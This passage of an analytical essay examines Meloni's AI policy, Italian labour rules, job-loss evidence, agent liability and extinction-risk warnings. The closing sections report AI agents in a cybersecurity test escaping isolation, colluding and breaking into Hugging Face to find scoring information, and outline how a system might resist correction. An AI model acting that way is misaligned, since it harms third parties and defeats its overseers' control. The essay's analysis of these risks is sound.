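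Her fees may change as well. Italy has "fair compensation" rules to protect professionals from underpayment, mainly by large clients. The cabinet set a twelve-month deadline for adding AI to the official fee parameters, including those for lawyers, according to the system's risk class. It wanted to prevent automation from devaluing intellectual work, and this measure probably comes closest to addressing Meloni's fear for middle-class incomes. But risk classes are an odd basis for fees because they reflect a system's danger to people's safety and rights, which has little to do with how much labour it saves. For example, a drafting tool could be low-risk and still do most of the work a lawyer used to do.

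None of this does much to help the trainee who would once have written the first draft, because the law regulates how a senior lawyer uses her AI assistant but leaves her free not to hire another person.

### Testing the forecast

Meloni predicts that skilled work will be exposed to AI, leading to job losses and a poorer middle class, and then to concentrated wealth. Any of these steps might not happen, even if the one before it does.

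There is good evidence that skilled work is exposed to AI. Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025), in the International Labour Organization's *Generative AI and Jobs*, scored nearly 30,000 work tasks using a survey of workers in Poland, expert judgement and AI predictions. They concluded that a quarter of the world's workers, and 34% in high-income countries, have jobs with some exposure to generative AI, meaning that it could do some of their tasks. Only 3.3% of workers worldwide are in the most exposed category. Clerks are the most exposed, but Gmyrek and colleagues also found growing exposure in software, finance and media. They expect AI to change most exposed jobs rather than eliminate them.

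Evidence that AI has eliminated jobs is mixed. The Italian employment totals Meloni gave in May show no losses, but few Italian firms had much AI that could replace workers. Istat, the national statistics office, found that 16.4% of companies with at least ten employees used some form of AI in 2025, twice the share in 2024. Record employment is therefore weak evidence of what will happen once most firms adopt AI.

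Denmark provides a better test, because Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) could link surveys of chatbot use to official records of pay and hours. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, they studied 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including journalists and lawyers. They found no significant effect on earnings or hours and ruled out average effects of more than 1%. This is a serious objection to Meloni's account of the first two years after ChatGPT, but it is much weaker evidence about AI agents, since the data end in 2024.

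American data are more worrying, especially for young people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used ADP payroll records and found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend predicted, as Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs*. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs.

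The Burning Glass report attributes the gap to people whom companies never hired, rather than to layoffs, and names AI only as a possible cause. Higher interest rates and excessive hiring just after the pandemic could explain part of it, and any such estimate assumes the old trend would have continued. Job applicants seem to be the ones in trouble. If the American pattern reaches Italy, it will expose a mismatch in Italian law, because Decree 179 is weakest when software rejects an applicant and strongest when an employer dismisses someone.

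There is no good evidence yet that AI is shrinking the middle class. Italian workers have lost purchasing power, however. The OECD calculated in its *Employment Outlook 2025* that real wages in Italy at the start of 2025 were still 7.5% below their level of early 2021. Inflation caused the fall while employment was rising and before most firms used AI. Workers can therefore lose ground even when job totals look excellent, so Meloni's employment record doesn't answer her own warning. Lower real wages also mean that Italian workers would face any shock from AI in a weak position.

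Her prediction about wealth has some support in theory. Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025), in the International Monetary Fund paper *AI Adoption and Inequality*, combined household data with a model of how firms automate tasks. They found that AI could narrow the wage gap, because it displaces some high earners, but still widen the wealth gap, because those high earners own more of the capital whose returns rise. Unlike in Meloni's picture, many of the professionals she wants to protect could lose as employees but gain as shareholders. However, this result comes from a model, and nobody has yet measured such an effect in Italy.

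### Too little protection, too little money, or too much fear

Italian unions mostly accept the principle that AI should assist. The union FAST Confsal, quoted in Il Giornale del Lazio's *Roma* (2026), welcomes a limit on software that assigns shifts, reads telemetry and suggests performance ratings, and that has often operated in a legal grey area until now. The metalworkers' union FIM-CISL, in its *Manifesto AI FIM CISL 2026* (2026), praises the EU's rules and expects AI to create new occupations as well as automate repetitive tasks, but insists that unions must have a fundamental role in governing the change.

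CGIL, the largest confederation, says the government doesn't give them that role. In May, CGIL (2026) told a parliamentary committee that, for the fourth year running, ministers had prepared a May Day labour decree without formal, structured talks with unions and employers. The decree was partly meant to combat *caporalato digitale*, the exploitation of workers through apps. In a dossier titled *DL n. 62/2026* (2026), the Democratic Party argued that the decree failed to do so and would encourage contracts that undercut established unions. The Chamber of Deputies approved the decree by 137 votes to 73.

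The government has since partly addressed the complaint about apps. A draft decree of July 2026 would require a human to make any decision to suspend or end a platform worker's contract or close an account, and would void any made otherwise, according to Radiocor's *Lavoro*. Couriers would also get a written explanation within 15 days. The draft is stricter than the general rule in Decree 179, which forbids only decisions that are *entirely* automated. Meloni can't claim all the credit, because an EU directive obliged Italy to legislate on platform work by December 2026.

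The critics have a stronger case on money. The cabinet promised adults AI courses, retraining and help with returning to work, but gave no figure for them in its June communiqué. It did give one for schools, EUR 100 million to train teachers, partly to deal with social media and digital addiction. The education ministry put the total for its initiatives at EUR 300 million, according to Santucci's *Il Cdm approva la normativa sull'IA. Ecco cosa prevede* (2026). Yet according to Governo italiano's *Relazione tecnica* (2026), a draft report on costs, the decree on training and work would place no new burden on public finances, so most of the money presumably comes from existing budgets. If Meloni expects the labour market to expel millions of people, this funding is very little preparation. The cabinet also set lower maximum fines than the AI Act allows and described them as proportionate.

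Ministers reply that Italy has moved faster than its neighbours. Alfredo Mantovano, the cabinet secretary, called it the first country with a comprehensive national framework and said the rest of Europe seemed less advanced. He may be right about the legislation, but its timing is little guide to how many workers it will help.

Other critics would tell Meloni to worry less. INAPP, a public institute that studies employment policy, wrote in its *Policy Brief Cagliari* that numerous studies had produced no shared view of how AI will affect employment. It considered AI together with Italy's demographic problem and saw a chance to raise productivity. Italy's population is ageing and its workforce is likely to shrink, so a technology that reduces the need for labour could partly fill the gap. That argument is strongest where the shortages are in jobs AI can do. A country can run short of nurses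 and builders while its young lawyers look for work, and Meloni's plan to retrain adults would then have to move people between very different occupations.

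## AI agents and the comparison with warnings of catastrophe

In the summer of 2026 Meloni began to talk about AI agents, systems that plan and act over many steps towards a goal with little human input. Unlike most chatbots, an agent can do damage while nobody is watching. These remarks are the closest she has come to the views of researchers who fear that AI could escape human control and kill everyone, although she draws a different conclusion.

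### The speech at Evian

The G7 leaders discussed AI on 17 June 2026, the last day of their Evian summit, according to Arab News' *Trump and G7 leaders discuss future of AI* (2026). Meloni spoke behind closed doors, and the newspaper La Stampa published her text on 14 September. According to Zazoom's *Intelligenza artificiale Meloni mette al muro le big tech* (2026), she opened by calling AI the most disruptive technological revolution in human history, able for the first time to take over thought, the function that had always set human beings apart. She then revealed that an algorithm had written those lines from a few instructions.

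The trick was good evidence that listeners can no longer tell who wrote a speech, but weaker evidence that machines can think. Meloni had been making this argument in public for three years, so a language model only had to imitate it. Still, speechwriting is skilled intellectual work that governments normally pay people to do.

Secolo d'Italia's *Intelligenza artificiale, Meloni mette al muro le big tech* (2026) lists jobs, responsibility for autonomous agents and digital identity as Meloni's three concerns. She had warned about fabricated content since 2023, but now she had a specific remedy, which Rossi's *AI, l'avvertimento di Meloni. Difesa della persona con regole globali* (2026) describes as binding global standards for tracing AI-generated content and systems to certify people's digital identity. She wrote that living in a world where people can't tell true from false means giving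 up "the basis of democracy".

Tracing works when companies comply, but someone who runs a model on a private computer can leave the mark out, so an unmarked video might still be fake. Certified identity would help honest people prove who they are, but depending on the design, it could also give governments or companies a record of what each person does online. That could conflict with Meloni's aim of protecting privacy.

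Meloni called her general approach "technological humanism". Euronews' *Dibattito sui limiti dell'AI* (2026) summarises it as global standards to protect work, privacy and "human sovereignty". This is close to what she had long called human-centred AI, though the word "sovereignty" puts more emphasis on who decides.

Meloni's most original point was that the West might lose its lead in AI to authoritarian states even without regulation. Opponents of regulation say it would end that lead. If AI is above all "a multiplier of data", she argued, regimes without privacy laws may end up with the most data to process. Rossi adds that these regimes can try out applications with fewer legal obstacles. Meloni is probably right about surveillance, and perhaps about medical records. Her argument is weaker for general-purpose models, which also depend on chips, researchers and text that anyone can collect.

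Her point also makes her remedy harder to achieve, because the regimes would lose their advantage under global privacy rules and so have good reason to refuse them. They might be more willing to sign an agreement about a danger they share, such as loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions.

The summit produced no binding rules. At a closed lunch with the leaders, Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led alliance to set them, and Canada agreed, according to *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026). In *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, Bitter (2026) calculates that digital matters made up 47% of the leaders' commitments in 2025 but a smaller share at Evian, largely because the leaders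 made so many commitments there in total.

On 12 October Meloni raised the issue again, telling Assolombarda, an employers' association based in Milan, that governing AI was urgent but had to happen "at a global level", the news agency askanews reported. She said Italy looked with interest at every initiative in that direction. A US-led alliance would not be global, but her wording does not rule out Italy joining one.

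### Limits that nobody specified

Between those two appeals, on 2 July, she told the UIL union congress in Padua why AI agents worry her. She said an agent keeps working towards its goal after people stop giving it instructions, involves other agents, and lacks "all the limits that have not been specified". She asked who is to blame if this causes harm, the person who gave the first command, the platform or the programmer. Radiocor quotes her as saying that nobody can answer today, and that under the rule of law no power can exist without responsibility. She had put the question to the heads of the main AI companies and to the other G7 leaders, and intended to raise it again.

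AI safety researchers have worked for years on the problem in her remark about limits. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei and colleagues, gives the example of a robot whose goal is to move a box across a room. If the goal covers only the box, the robot has no reason to avoid a vase of water in its path and may knock it over. The designer can add a rule about vases, but nobody can list everything else that people would rather keep intact.

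Meloni and these researchers both see danger in the gap between what people ask for and what they want, and neither account depends on a malicious machine. But Meloni overstates this danger. An agent built on a language model has learned a great deal about ordinary expectations, so if a customer asks it for a cheap flight, it will rarely try to steal a ticket, even if nobody told it not to. Many researchers now worry at least as much about training. Developers reward a system for results they can score, and it may learn to get the score in ways they would never approve. Adding more rules to the list doesn't solve this problem, because the system may break a rule even when it can state it.

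"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" explores ways to build a robot that does not knock over a vase while it works, whereas Meloni wants to know who pays when an AI agent causes damage.

That is a reasonable question for a head of government, but it can be answered. Article 2050 of the Italian Civil Code makes anyone who causes harm through a dangerous activity pay for it, unless they prove they took every suitable precaution. From 9 December 2026, an EU directive will make producers liable to individuals for defective software, including AI, without proof of fault. Meloni's cabinet approved a draft decree on civil and criminal liability for AI about three weeks before she spoke, according to the legal bulletin *Diritto e nuove tecnologie. Rubrica di aggiornamento dell'OGID* (2026).

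Proof is the harder problem, because if agents from three companies in three countries work on a task together, the victim may be unable to show whose mistake caused the damage, or even know where to sue. Chan, Alden and Bjola (2026), in *G7 France*, a publication for the Evian summit, argue that autonomous systems expose the limits of fragmented regulation, and ask the G7 for shared standards and cross-border oversight. Meloni's case for global rules is stronger on agents than on jobs, since a country can retrain its own workers but can't easily trace an agent abroad.

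### The warnings of catastrophe

On 30 May 2023, two weeks after Meloni's first speech on AI in Reykjavik, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI, as well as Amodei, Hassabis and Sam Altman of OpenAI. They wanted governments to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. That November, 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration at the summit Meloni attended, recognising a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

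The argument that people could lose control of AI usually goes as follows:

1. Developers do not write an advanced system's goals line by line. They train it by rewarding good results, and they can't yet reliably read off what it has learned to pursue.
2. A system may therefore pursue something other than what they intended, and still behave well in tests.
3. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, computing power and access, and harder to reach once somebody has switched the system off. A capable system may resist correction for that reason alone, without any fear of death.
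4. If such systems become better than people at planning, persuasion and research, and companies give them wide access, people may be unable to stop them.
5. What happens next depends on the systems' goals. If those goals leave no room for human beings, people could lose power permanently or die out.

Researchers have observed the first two steps in existing systems and have seen some resistance to correction in experiments. The fourth step is a forecast about how fast AI improves and how much access companies allow. The last step is the least certain, because a system beyond human control would not necessarily harm everyone. Someone could accept the first three steps and still expect engineers to catch the problem in time.

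In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he judged current models to be low-risk. The Center for AI Safety reported both in its newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). On 8 October Bengio went further and gave the advice stated in the title of *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026).

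La Stampa published Meloni's speech during this debate, and Euronews pointed out in its headline that she had asked for global rules before Anthropic's warning. Her earlier calls were mostly about other dangers, and she does not seem to have spoken publicly of human extinction.

It is less clear whether she has spoken of loss of control. At the UN in 2023 she asked that technology remain at the service of people "and not vice versa", according to the Italian text in *L' "Intelligenza Artificiale" nel discorso di Giorgia Meloni, alle Nazioni Unite*. In her message to the Seoul summit in 2024, published by Agenzia Vista, she wanted AI "controlled by man". She explains these phrases in terms of work, democracy and law, though someone who feared a machine takeover could also use them. She came closest to discussing loss of control in Padua, where she described an agent that carries on without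 limits, but she asked who would be to blame, not whether anyone could stop it.

Meloni's government signed the Bletchley Declaration, which also mentions unintended problems of control. Italy has therefore officially recognised the risk, but Meloni has not made it one of her own themes. CEPA, a Washington think tank, wrote before the 2024 summit that she was concerned above all about the threat to jobs, and her speeches since then mostly fit that description.

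### Where the two warnings differ

Meloni fears for people's livelihoods, democracy and human dignity. In the future she fears, much of the population has lost its work and standing but is still alive. Coxon and Hubinger fear that nobody will survive, which would leave no later generation to repair the damage.

The two warnings also differ on the cause of harm. Most of the harm Meloni describes would come from AI that does what its owners want, such as replacing staff or producing a convincing fake, while loss of control would come from AI that does something its developers did not want. Solving the safety researchers' problem could therefore make hers worse, because a perfectly obedient system would be safer to put in charge of an office, and employers would have one less reason to keep the people who work there. The two warnings overlap on agents, because an agent can harm a third party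 without anyone intending it.

In Padua, Meloni gave no probability or date for the job losses she fears, whereas Hubinger gave both for extinction. His figure is a personal judgement, since there are no past cases to count, but other AI researchers also see a risk. When Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the median answer was a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Researchers who build AI are not necessarily good at forecasting its effects. But even if Hubinger's figure is ten times too high, the risk would still be about 1% over ten years, far more than any government would accept from a power station.

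People who fear catastrophe disagree about remedies. In September 2025 the activist Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters to demand a global moratorium on AI development, leggezero reported in *Our Appeal for the Future of AI (and Humans)*. Bengio appealed to the companies' own staff. Amodei and Hassabis want governments to agree on rules while their companies continue to build. Meloni is closest to them, because she wants rules and investment and has not asked for a halt. Her rules, however, are about tracing content, proving identity and assigning blame. Someone who accepted the loss-of-control argument would first want outside tests of powerful systems before release, and an authority able to stop a system.

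### Who is to blame for the Hugging Face break-in?

In July 2026, the same month as the Padua speech, AI agents made by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They were taking part in a test of their cybersecurity skills, and nobody had asked them to attack the company. The independent evaluator METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been in contact with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They seemed to be looking mainly for information about how the test was scored.

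Meloni's question is easier to answer here than she suggested. She named three possible culprits, but OpenAI developed the agents and apparently also gave them their task, so there is no separate customer to share the blame. California sued the company on 16 November. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). If a court agrees, it won't matter much that no employee ordered the break-in. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", which may be candid but does not settle whether the company should have foreseen the attack.

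The case would be much harder if a small firm had rented the agents and given them a vague instruction. The firm might blame the developer for an unsafe product, and the developer might blame the firm for careless use. Meloni is right that a victim could then wait years for an answer.

The break-in also shows a weakness in her account of limits. She said that agents lack any limits people haven't specified, but these agents were supposed to be isolated and got around that limit. A fuller list of instructions might not have stopped them. This time Hugging Face survived, and California can sue OpenAI. But safety researchers mainly need to know whether people could stop a more capable group of agents that behaved the same way, and a verdict against the company would not settle that.

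### Objections to both sides

The strongest complaint against Meloni's priorities is that a government can retrain a worker or compensate a company, but can't reverse an extinction. Liability has a similar weakness. A company can't pay more than it owns, so liability gives it too little reason to avoid a disaster that would cause far greater losses.

Meloni could reply that some measures help with both dangers. A firm that knows it will be held responsible for its agents has a reason to test them and restrict their access. She could add that a country with mass unemployment, where people no longer trust what they see, would be badly placed to control dangerous AI. The reply is fair, but it applies to only part of her programme, since certifying digital identities would do very little to stop a system that resists correction.

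Critics of the extinction warnings say the warnings draw attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Gebru, Bender and colleagues made this objection in their 2023 *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the "AI pause" letter*, a response to an open letter calling for a six-month halt to training the most powerful systems. They wanted regulators to focus on exploited workers, synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. Meloni would agree with much of that list.

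Safety researchers can reply that worrying about one danger need not make people worry less about another, and some evidence supports this. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read about catastrophic risks became more worried about them but no less worried about present harms, which still concerned them more. The experiments measured public opinion, though, and ministers have to divide limited time and money between the two kinds of risk.
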